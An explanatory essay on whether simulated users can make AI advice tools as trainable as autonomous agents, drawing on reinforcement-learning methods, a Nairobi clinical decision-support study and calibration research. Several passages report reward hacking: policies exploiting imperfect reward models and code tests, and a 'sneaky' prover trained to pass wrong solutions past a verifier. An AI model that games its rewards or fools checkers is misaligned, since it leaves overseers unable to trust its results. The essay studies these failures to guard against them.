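# Can user simulation make judgment-support tools as trainable as autonomous agents?

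## Why autonomous agents are easier to train than tools that support judgment

User simulation means training or testing an AI system with a model that stands in for its users. This model, often a language model like those behind chatbots, produces what a person might plausibly say or decide. User simulation matters more now that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring each of its attempts, has become a leading way to make language models more capable. Some kinds of work are easy to score automatically. For example, a program can run the code that a model has written and check whether it works. Advice to a doctor or an investor can't be scored this way until somebody acts on it, and sometimes it can't be scored even then.

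An *autonomous agent* carries out a task itself, and people judge it by the finished result. A *judgment-support tool* produces advice, explanation or analysis that a person uses to reach their own decision. If agents are much easier to train, developers may favor building them, and agents will improve faster than tools. People may then hand over decisions they would rather have made with help. One proposed remedy is to have a simulated person make a decision using the tool's output, and to score the tool by the quality of that decision.

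### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, because it assigns a probability to every response it might give. Suppose the policy receives an algebra problem and writes four solutions, with enough randomness that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the solutions score 1, 0, 0, 1, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make the first and last solutions more probable and the middle two less so. This process repeats with other problems, without anyone showing the policy how to do algebra.

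How large should each adjustment be? A widely used answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It grades each response against the others in its group. For a response with score r, the algorithm computes an "advantage":

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

In the example, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only one solution had been right, the average would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving the correct solution an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four solutions had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from that problem. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO on questions that are far too easy or far too hard.

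GRPO keeps training stable in two ways. It limits the benefit from changing a response's probability in one update, and it applies a penalty as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Its main advantage over the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, is that it uses the group average instead of a second network to estimate how well the policy should do on each question. However, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response has value only relative to others for the same prompt, so practitioners often generate many more responses than they would with other methods.

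Training can take a very large number of scored answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers in total. No human graded any of them during training. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same method, GRPO with a checker that returns 1 or 0.

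### What a checking program buys

A *verifiable reward* is a training score that a program computes by checking the result, for instance by running a unit test or comparing it with a known answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these rewards with scores from a model of human preferences, which earlier training methods relied on.

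In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known account of why such rewards matter so much. Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a moment to verify. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance. They do this once, and each answer then takes almost no effort to check, whether there are ten or five million.

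Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Even pass-or-fail checks can meet the last condition, since averaging their results over many examples gives a graded score.

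"Law" is a strong word for this. Part of Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But as he notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the benchmarks in his sample were already selected for being easy to verify. The mechanism he proposes is more persuasive than the track record. Fast and reliable checks allow many updates, each carrying a lot of information, which speeds up learning.

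Training on answers that are easy to check has a drawback for tools that give advice, because a model rewarded only for correct answers gets no reward for saying "I don't know". Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally trained model, left 480 questions unanswered in one set of factual questions, while DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy was modest on the questions that only R1 attempted. An extra guess does little harm when a program will check an agent's answers anyway, but a person taking advice may have no way to tell which answers are guesses.

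### A coding agent and a diagnostic adviser

A coding agent receives a programming problem, writes a program and submits it. A computer runs the program against test cases prepared in advance, and the score is either the fraction passed or simply pass or fail. A human reader's opinion of the code doesn't affect the score. Slow tests can still limit training. DeepSeek-AI reported that tests for realistic software engineering took so long to run that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to such tasks, and R1 improved little on them over its predecessor.

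*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians in the Nairobi clinics of Penda Health, a primary care network. It runs on a general language model inside the electronic medical record and reviews each visit as the clinician types. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and a red mark forces the clinician to read a warning, though they may still change nothing afterward.

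The tool's benefit also depended on whether clinicians acted on its advice. Penda's own reviewers graded 100 randomly chosen responses from an earlier version on a five-point scale, and gave 85 of them one of the top two marks. Yet clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. With the later version, 35% to 40% of visits at the start of the study ended with a serious warning unresolved, about the same rate as among clinicians who never saw the warnings. After Penda coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues, the rate fell to 20%.

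*Uptake* is what a person does with advice. They may ignore it, misread it, follow it, or change their mind because of it. At Penda, the benefit rose with uptake. Clinicians with the tool made 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it in the first month, and 16.0% fewer in the period after coaching began. For treatment errors, the figures were 4.3% and 12.7%. We can't attribute all of the improvement to coaching, because Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap. Errors in ordering tests moved slightly in the opposite direction. Still, a score based only on the text of the advice would not have detected most of what Penda had to fix.

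To train AI Consult as DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, a developer would need a clinician to react to every candidate piece of advice and someone to judge the reaction. For the study, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair, ranging from 0.22 to 0.29 across the four kinds of error on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models could take over some of this reviewing. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the same records, and on errors in history-taking the models agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. The tool reduced treatment errors by 19% to 22% according to the models' grades, but by 12.7% according to the physicians' grades. AI Consult also ran on an OpenAI model, so some of this gap may be due to the grading models favoring the kind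 of clinical notes that the tool encourages.

Scoring by what happens to patients is harder still. In a randomised trial of AI Consult reported in June 2026, the tool improved clinical decisions without significantly changing patients' short-term outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without, among more than 9,600 patients. Bad outcomes are rare in primary care whatever the clinician does, and detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a clinical reference service. That many would be needed for a single comparison between two versions of care, and the training loop makes such a comparison for every group of answers.

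### Four tests of trainability

A task can be easy to train for in some ways and hard in others, and a user simulator might help with only some of the difficulties. We judge how trainable a task is by four tests.

*Cost per score* is the time and money it takes to grade one attempt. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked volunteers to judge whether a human or an AI had written a short text, with an explanation to help them. Collecting 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people took four months. At that rate, collecting as many decisions as R1-Zero received scores would take more than eighty years. Paying people would shorten this a great deal, and a narrow tool may need far fewer scores. But even with payment, the loop needs scores for responses that the policy has *just* written. Because the policy keeps changing, decisions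 that people made about last month's explanations can't be used directly to grade today's. A test suite avoids this problem because it can grade new programs as easily as old ones.

*Accuracy of the score* is how closely the score tracks what people care about, before a model is trained to maximize it. A single human decision is weak evidence of how good the advice was. If one explanation leads 60% of readers to the right decision and another leads 50%, telling them apart at conventional statistical thresholds takes nearly 400 readers for each. Training can average out some of this noise across many explanations, but this requires more scores.

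*Accuracy that survives optimisation* is a separate requirement for a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the policy's score, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the scoring. *Over-optimisation* is training so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while performance on the real goal stalls or falls. For general helpfulness, where no program could check the result, DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses in which another model had picked the better one. It used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that longer use led the policy to exploit the reward. Agents can also exploit gaps in tests for code, so the difference between coding and advice is one of degree.

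*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks on AI systems that do research by whether passing the check means the result is true, and by how hard it is to pass without deserving to. Of its eight tiers, formal proof checkers are first, executable tests second, learned reward models fifth, human expert judgment sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work last. A simulated user is a learned model, so on this ranking it would start well below a test suite, though perhaps no lower than the human experts it might replace.

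*Breadth of tasks covered* is how much useful work one scoring method can reach. The same method can score any program that has tests, but a model of how volunteers judge short texts doesn't help predict how a Nairobi clinician will respond to a warning about antibiotics. Developers also can't count on training with checkable tasks to improve a model's performance on other tasks. In DeepSeek-AI's tests, training on reasoning problems improved reasoning a lot but raised scores on benchmarks of user preferences only a little.

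| Test | Coding agent scored by test cases | Diagnostic adviser scored through clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per score | One automatic run of the program | A patient visit and a review of the record |
| Accuracy of the score | High where the tests cover the task | Only fair agreement between reviewers; modest patient benefits hardly detectable |
| Accuracy that survives optimisation | Good, with gaps that an agent may find | Unknown: Korom and colleagues studied a prompted model, with no training on clinicians' reactions |
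| Breadth of tasks covered | Any code for which someone can write tests | One tool fitted to local guidelines and working habits |

The comparison is between two clear cases, but some agents do work that no test suite can check, such as writing a novel, and some tools help with questions that have known answers. For example, experimenters can check whether a tool helps people spot AI-written text, because they know where each text came from. Even then, they lack a cheap supply of people to read the tool's explanations.

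### Simulated people as a bridge

A *user simulator* is any model that stands in for a person during training or testing. A *decision simulator* predicts the choice or forecast a person makes after seeing advice. For example, given a patient's record and a warning, it might estimate a 70% chance that the clinician withdraws the antibiotic. A *conversation simulator* writes the person's side of a dialogue, including questions, information and objections. Developers can build either kind quickly by prompting a general language model to act as a user, which gives a *role-played simulator*. It takes longer to build a *fitted simulator*, which is trained on records of what real people said or decided.

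In July 2025, Jessy Lin and Nicholas Tomlin made an early, clear case for using such models to extend reinforcement learning, in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*. Like Wei, they start from the observation that reinforcement learning works where success is easy to verify, so developers have applied it to mathematics and code. But much valuable work, such as tutoring, involves another person throughout, and the right move depends on how that person would respond. A tutor has to find the explanation that clears up a particular student's misconception. To learn that by trial and error, a model needs an environment with people in it. Real people are slow, so other language models are the natural substitute.

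The alternative is to collect examples of experts doing the work and train a model to imitate them. Lin and Tomlin argue that this becomes too expensive as tasks stretch to a week or more, and that for help with discoveries at the edge of human knowledge there may be no examples to imitate. Human understanding may also now be the bottleneck, since a user can already start a hundred agents and receive a book-length report but can absorb only so much of it. If so, training should reward what helps people understand, which requires some model of how people come to understand things.

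They also separate simulating how a user behaves from deciding whether the interaction succeeded, which a different mechanism can handle. In a coding task with an unclear request, a simulated user may answer the agent's questions while ordinary tests grade the finished program. The same division applies to advice. A decision simulator can predict that a clinician will withdraw the antibiotic, but a separate *outcome check* has to establish whether withdrawing it was right.

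Lin and Tomlin devote most of their essay to how role-played users differ from real ones, chiefly by being too knowledgeable and too cooperative. They expect training to exploit every such difference. They suggest that a simulator may only need to be accurate about the behaviour that matters for a given task, rather than copy a person faithfully. The proposal for judgment-support tools depends on something like this being true.

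### The proposal in six premises

The proposal that user simulation could make judgment-support tools as trainable as autonomous agents goes further than Lin and Tomlin do, and it depends on six premises.

1. **Advice is worth what the resulting decision is worth.** A brilliant analysis that nobody acts on has no value by this standard, and a plain sentence that prevents a mistake has a lot.
2. **A model can predict that decision cheaply.** Otherwise developers are back to recruiting volunteers.
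3. **The prediction stays accurate while developers optimise advice against it.** Accuracy on the advice people have already seen is not enough, because training produces advice that nobody has seen.
4. **The decision can be scored.** There must be an outcome check, and it must be affordable.
5. **A higher score means better judgment and not obedience.** The person should be deciding better, and not merely doing as the tool suggests.
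6. **The gain is larger for tools than for agents.** If simulation helped both equally, the gap between them would stay where it is.

Shu and colleagues give the first premise a precise form. Let *x* be the case, *e* the advice, *y* the true state of affairs and *a* the action that a person might take. Write P(*a* | *x*, *e*) for the share of people who would take that action after seeing that advice, and U(*a*, *y*) for how good the action is, given the truth. Then

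value of the advice = sum over all actions *a* of P(*a* | *x*, *e*) × U(*a*, *y*)

If a right decision counts 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula gives the share of people whom the advice leads to the right decision. A warning that moves 80% of clinicians to the correct treatment scores higher than a more thorough one that moves 60%. A decision simulator supplies an estimate of P, and an outcome check supplies U. Their product gives every new piece of advice a score within moments, which the training loop had lacked.

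The first premise leaves out the effect of advice on later decisions. During the Penda study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. The clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes before the tool could point them out. A score based only on the clinician's current decision would miss that benefit. A developer could extend the formula to later decisions, but the simulator would then have to predict how people learn, which is much harder than predicting one choice.

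Because of the premise about obedience, the proposal could succeed by its own measure and still disappoint. The formula doesn't distinguish a reader who weighed the evidence from one who copied the tool's conclusion. Suppose the AI alone is right 90% of the time and a person alone 60%. The surest way to raise the score is then to make the person comply, and a tool trained to do that is effectively an autonomous agent whose decisions a person signs. This would be acceptable for some purposes, since a patient wants the right drug and may not care how the clinician chose it. But it would fail anyone who supports the proposal because it keeps people using their own judgment.

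Lin and Tomlin's argument does not settle whether simulated users would help tools more than agents, since several of their examples are agents. A customer-service agent and a coding agent that must ask what the user meant would both benefit from practice with simulated people. Tools might gain more because they have less to train on now. A coding agent already has its tests, and a simulated user improves only the part of the work that involves talking. An adviser such as AI Consult has no comparable source of scores, so even a mediocre simulator might make training possible. Whether that would make tools as trainable as agents depends on how good the scores are, and on how long they stay good once the tool is trained to maximize them.

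## Using another model as the reader of advice

The easiest way to predict how a person will respond to advice is to have another language model read it, because this doesn't require recording real decisions first. A developer can use a role-played simulator as it is, or train a smaller, faster model to imitate one.

Three groups developed versions of this idea in 2024. Current models would easily beat the accuracy of the models they trained, but their experiments are still worth studying because all three groups tested the results with people.

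### Scoring a paragraph by the forecast it leads to

Language models often state false claims as confidently as true ones, and people who believe them make bad decisions. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to train a model whose writing shows how far to trust it. For example, a model that is unsure of a patient's diagnosis could write a note that gives condition A a 60% chance and mentions B and C as alternatives, instead of naming only A. The doctor could then weigh treating A against ordering more tests.

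Forecasts are *calibrated* when their probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true, so that about 60% of the claims given a 60% chance are correct. Researchers could already calibrate short answers that come with a single probability. A paragraph is harder to calibrate because it contains many claims and may express confidence in phrases such as "I am fairly sure". Band and colleagues therefore measured the calibration of the reader's forecasts, calling a model *linguistically calibrated* for a given reader if its text leads that reader to make calibrated ones. The same paragraph could then be calibrated for one person and mislead another who takes "fairly sure" to mean 95%.

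In one of their examples, the model has to write a paragraph about a well-known novel, and the only clue to its title is that a boy on board a ship conceals himself in an apple barrel. A reader then uses the paragraph to work out which book it is, spreading probability over possible titles. The true answer is *Treasure Island*, and the model's reward is

reward = log(probability the reader gives to the true answer)

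If the reader assigns *Treasure Island* a probability of 75%, the model's reward is −0.29, using natural logarithms. If the reader assigns it 10%, the reward is −2.30. The highest possible reward is zero, which the model gets when the reader is certain of the right answer.

The reward is based on the forecast, not on the decision a reader makes with it. Band and colleagues would have liked to reward good decisions directly, but found it too difficult to trace how what people learn from a text affects what they later do. They justify rewarding forecasts instead with a result from decision theory. If forecasts are calibrated in the strongest sense, acting as if they were true works at least as well as any other rule for turning them into actions, whatever the stakes. The weaker calibration they measured in their experiments guarantees this only for the choice between naming an answer and saying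 "I don't know" for a fixed penalty.

### Why confident error costs so much

The logarithm stops the model from overstating its case. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, A and B, and A is correct in 60% of similar cases. The model's text can affect how confident the reader is in A.

| Reader's probability for A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
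| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |

The average score is highest when the reader gives A a 60% chance of being correct, which is the true probability. Pushing the reader from 60% to 99% gains 0.50 when A is correct and loses 3.69 when it isn't, so exaggerating this much raises the average only if A is correct more than 88% of the time.

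A *proper scoring rule* is one under which a forecaster can't improve the average score by reporting something other than the true probabilities. It is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse, as with the logarithmic score. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the reward were the probability that the reader gives to the true answer, and one of two possible answers had a 60% chance of being true. A 60% forecast for that answer would average 0.52 and a 99% forecast 0.598, so the model would do best by making readers certain of the more likely answer.

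To score well, a model must be knowledgeable as well as honest about its uncertainty. A model that is right 90% of the time, and leads its reader to forecast 90%, averages −0.33, about half the loss of the honest 60% forecast. The penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true answer approaches zero, so Band and colleagues capped it by treating any probability below one in 10,000 as one in 10,000.

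### A reader made of two small models

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta that didn't usually say how confident it was. For each of 10,000 topics, they had Llama write eight paragraphs and asked Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to merge them into one. Claude attached a degree of confidence to each claim based on how many of the eight paragraphs contained it. A claim that appeared in six might be introduced with "I estimate with 75% confidence". They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.

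The next step, reinforcement learning, required a reader that could score paragraphs quickly. This surrogate reader consists of two models. One extracts every possible answer to the question from the paragraph, and the other assigns each answer a probability. Because the second model judges each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to one. The reward therefore includes a penalty for totals that differ from one. Without this penalty, a paragraph could earn a high reward by getting the reader to put 90% on several contradictory answers.

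Band and colleagues prompted Claude 2 to read paragraphs and make forecasts, then trained the two smaller models to reproduce its forecasts. The surrogate reader therefore imitates a model playing the role of a reader, and no human forecasts went into it. Its advantage is speed, which matters because training required about 770,000 scores (1,500 steps with 512 paragraphs in each).

Band and colleagues defend using a model as the reader by arguing that reading isn't fundamentally hard. If a paragraph lists the possible answers with a percentage for each, the reader can forecast mostly by copying them. Their method also encourages the writing model to produce paragraphs like this, because the surrogate reader interprets them most reliably.

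### What people did with the paragraphs

The main test used trivia questions that the model hadn't trained on. For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another copy of Llama with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, without any statements of confidence. They measured *expected calibration error*, which is zero when calibration is perfect. It groups forecasts by confidence and averages the gap between how confident the readers were and how often they were right.

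| Training | Accuracy, simulated readers | Calibration error, simulated readers | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Taught to express confidence, before reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Then rewarded through the surrogate reader | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

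People's calibration improved almost as much as the simulation predicted, even though the training used no human forecasts. They got better at recognizing when the text was likely to be wrong, but they didn't get noticeably more questions right.

The surrogate reader accounts for only part of the improvement over the top row, because most of it was already there before the surrogate reader scored anything. The model in the top row never expresses doubt, so its readers are almost fully confident every time, and its calibration error is simply the share of answers that are wrong. Any sensible hedging would have reduced that error. The fairer comparison is between the lower two rows, where human calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.116 and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

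Prompting a stronger model could also improve calibration substantially. On 1,000 of the trivia questions, with simulated readers, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.220. Asking it to state probabilities reduced this only to 0.212, but giving it eight examples of the merged paragraphs reduced it to 0.119, close to what the much smaller Llama reached through training.

The calibrated model kept some of its advantage on unfamiliar subjects. On biomedical questions written by experts, its calibration error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model rewarded for correct answers, although both were right less than 40% of the time. Band and colleagues tested this only with simulated readers.

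The instructions limit what the human results show about ordinary readers. Both the people and Claude had to ignore what they already knew about the answer, and the people also had to take the paragraphs literally. This is a reasonable test of whether a text conveys its confidence clearly. But readers who must ignore their own knowledge have no grounds for disagreeing with the text, and disagreement is a large part of why uptake is hard to predict.

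The way participants were selected also raised the agreement between people and the simulator. Band and colleagues screened 117 crowdworkers with an unambiguous example, kept the 32 who gave the expected response, and chose the best 15 after a longer test. They later dropped five of the 15 and discarded their answers because their agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. Even so, the confidence levels that people and Claude inferred from the same paragraphs correlated at only 0.63. The correlation between two people reading the same paragraph was 0.89, though on a small sample.

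So the simulated readers were nearly right on average but often differed from people on particular paragraphs. Random differences do little harm, but a model under training could have exploited consistent ones. The human and simulated results matched closely, which suggests that the model didn't exploit them much.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), the listener only has to accept or reject an answer, which is simpler than making a forecast. The method, also called LACIE, has a speaker model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model plays the listener. An answer key shows which answers are right. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one count equally as the best outcomes. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst.

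From these rankings the researchers made about 14,000 pairs of better and worse answers to the same question. They trained the speaker on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. A model can improve its ranking by changing its tone as well as its facts. After training, the speaker hedged more when it was wrong and gave more supporting detail when it was right. It also began to say "I don't know", though none of its training examples did. Some of its confident answers became rude, including one that gave "Duh" as its justification for the month of the Pearl Harbor attack.

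The listener was supposed to judge answers by how confident they sounded, as a person who didn't know the answer would. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told it to ignore its own knowledge, but it had trouble doing so. They therefore deleted the answer from each response and had the listener judge the remaining words. Any knowledgeable model asked to play an uninformed person can have the same trouble. Claude was given a similar instruction in the study of linguistic calibration, and some of its knowledge may have influenced its forecasts too.

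Five crowdworkers then judged answers from the speaker before and after training. The researchers excluded questions the workers could already answer, leaving 79 answers from the original speaker and 78 from the trained one. Workers accepted 32 wrong answers from the original speaker and 17 from the trained one, a drop of 47%. They accepted 31 right answers before training and 30 after. Both sets contained 37 right answers, so in this sample training had made the speaker's wrong answers easier to recognise without increasing its knowledge.

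This test is small and doesn't show how much the listener contributed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained a speaker on correctness alone, with no listener. LACIE was clearly better than this speaker at helping simulated listeners separate right answers from wrong ones, but the human test compared LACIE only with the untrained speaker. Some of the benefit to people might therefore have come from training on correct answers.

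### A weak checker in place of the reader

Unlike trivia answers, which are easy to read even when they are hard to trust, long solutions can be hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a large model only to get the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether a solution was correct.

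To prevent this, they trained the large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller *verifier* that estimates whether a solution is correct. The verifier stands in for a person who can check some work but couldn't easily produce it. The prover was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated highly, but these had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all rounds so far, including the wrong ones that earlier verifiers had rated highly.

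The sneaky prover distinguishes this method from training against a fixed reader. A model may find the weaknesses of a surrogate reader that never changes. Here the researchers search for weaknesses on purpose and use what they find to make the next verifier harder to fool. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes were subtler.

Although the training had used only the small verifier, the contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. It solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*, and suggest that developers might avoid it by letting one model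 solve the problem in its own way and training another to explain the solution.

The benefit depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover and on checking solutions against an answer key. Verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. When the prover's reward came from the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct, each round ended in over-optimisation, with the prover's accuracy falling below 20% as its score kept rising. Training new verifiers on these failures generally delayed the collapse, but human judges became no better at assessing the solutions. That human test was a pilot with design flaws, so it is only weak evidence that the method fails.

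Mathematics also suits a model reader unusually well, because a gap in a calculation hinders every reader and the contractors had no prior opinion about the answer. A hurried person will plausibly get lost at the steps a small model can't follow. The model's failures are a much weaker guide to whether a doctor will trust a recommendation that contradicts their first impression.

### A weaker partner that continues the work

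*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has a weaker model use a text while it is still being written, instead of judging the finished text by forecasting, accepting or checking. Both models start as copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One copy, the *senior*, learns during training, and the other, the *junior*, stays unchanged. They write each solution to a mathematics problem together, with a coin flip at every new word deciding which of them continues. A program checks the final answer, and the senior learns from the result using GRPO, described in the previous section. If the senior writes something that the junior can't continue sensibly, the solution tends to fail and the senior loses the reward.

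The frequent switching guards against cheating. If the models changed places only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never finishing one. Switching at new words makes this harder, because the senior can hardly avoid starting them.

In the test, the senior and junior took turns writing whole steps of reasoning, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. A senior trained in the ordinary way solved 55.6% of competition problems alone and 52.4% with the junior, keeping 94.3% of its solo performance. The tandem-trained senior solved 54.9% alone and 54.7% with the junior, keeping 99.8%. This difference is uncertain, because the two teams' scores were only 2.3 points apart and each has a standard error of about that size. But the tandem-trained senior did better with the junior than the ordinary senior did on all four sets of problems, and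 its reasoning was also easier for the junior to predict word by word.

Jiao and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that tandem training just keeps the senior close to its original self, by training seniors with an explicit penalty for drifting from the junior. A light penalty did not change how much performance survived the handovers. A heavy one raised that share to 98.0%, but the senior then solved only 50.2% of problems alone.

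Even so, Jiao and colleagues caution that joint success doesn't show that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The junior might correct the senior's mistakes, handle a separate part of the problem, or work out the answer partly by itself. The same would be true of a person who reached a good decision with a tool's help. The junior is also an odd substitute for a person, because it began as an exact copy of the senior and shares its vocabulary and habits. The researchers would like to use partners that match particular levels of human skill, but they note that good ones don't yet exist for general-purpose language models.

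### When a model reader is enough

*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured how far an ordinary prompted model is from a human reader. Thirty undergraduates in science and engineering answered questions about recent research, read about it, and answered the same questions again without looking back. They could always choose "I do not know". A language model that answered directly never chose that option and was far too accurate. Its rate of correct answers differed from the students' by 61 percentage points on average.

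Telling the model to play different kinds of student barely helped. Making it write a short note of what it remembered and answer from the note alone helped more, cutting the difference to 53 points. Adding "I do not know" as an option cut the difference to 40. Having the model state a probability for each answer, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities, cut it to 33. By then the overall mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers was close to the students', but the predictions for individual questions were still poor.

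Soós and colleagues tuned this simulated reader to the students' answers and used it to choose articles for training a science-news writer. In a new test, people who read the resulting articles answered 88.1% of questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for people who read articles from a strong alternative system. But the first group had also known slightly more beforehand, so the two groups' gains were nearly equal. The new articles did better on a measure that adjusts for how much each group had left to learn. The simulated reader poorly predicted which topics people would learn more about. The researchers used it only to filter examples, and they warn that a model trained directly against it could exploit its quirks.

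Compared with the 2024 experiments, this adds two requirements for a realistic reader. It should forget things, and it should often not know the answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had avoided both problems by hiding the answer and asking only for a reaction to tone. The more a task depends on what people know or remember, the less a developer can rely on prompting alone. Shu and colleagues found, for instance, that people trying to spot AI-written text reached 55.1% accuracy with a tool trained on a language model's simulated decisions, compared with 63.7% with one trained on real human decisions.

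A model reader is therefore enough when reading mostly means extracting what the advice states, and the person adds little of their own. A traveller who asks whether a mountain road is likely to be open tomorrow, and reads that the chance is 70%, will probably believe something close to 70%. A language model can predict that without any human data, and the logarithmic reward will then train the tool to give percentages that match its own estimates. A model reader may also be enough for training a tool to show where an argument has a gap, if the checker is weaker than the writer and the training uses an answer key to verify what is correct.

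A model that takes the text literally and has no view of its own is not enough to evaluate most of the advice that motivated the proposal. The clinicians in Nairobi had examined the patient, held their own view, and often ignored correct warnings. Such a model would have predicted that they'd follow those warnings, and would have given the tool a high score for advice that had no effect.

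## Training advice on a model of recorded human decisions

A simulator can learn that people ignore or misread advice if developers fit it to records of people doing so. Researchers show people advice, record their decisions, and fit a model that predicts those decisions. They then adjust the advice until the model predicts better decisions. Shu and colleagues tested this approach most directly by training a language model to write hints that help people spot AI-written text. The method is easier to follow in an earlier experiment, where researchers adjusted only a number on the screen.

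### Adjusting the confidence that people see

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which period a painting came from or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw advice on the same scale and could move their mark. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI system, and it was right about 80% of the time. The 246 participants produced 7,871 of these before-and-after records.

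People changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time. The researchers therefore built their model of human behaviour in two parts. One predicted whether a person would respond to the advice, and the other predicted how large the change would be if they did. Both used the person's starting answer, the advice, and background facts such as age and opinion of AI.

Next, they used this model to choose how confident the advice should look. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the adjustment was

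displayed log-odds = α × actual log-odds + β

If α and β were both 1, advice with a 60% chance of being right would be shown as 80%, and 90% would be shown as 96%. The researchers searched for the α and β that led to the best final answers according to their model of people. The values they found made the advice look more confident than it was.

They then tested the adjusted advice on new people, 50 for each of four tasks, half of whom saw the original confidence instead. Accuracy improved on nearly every task. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the adjusted advice. Advice adjusted using a fitted simulator had therefore helped real people, even in a country where none of the simulator's data was collected.

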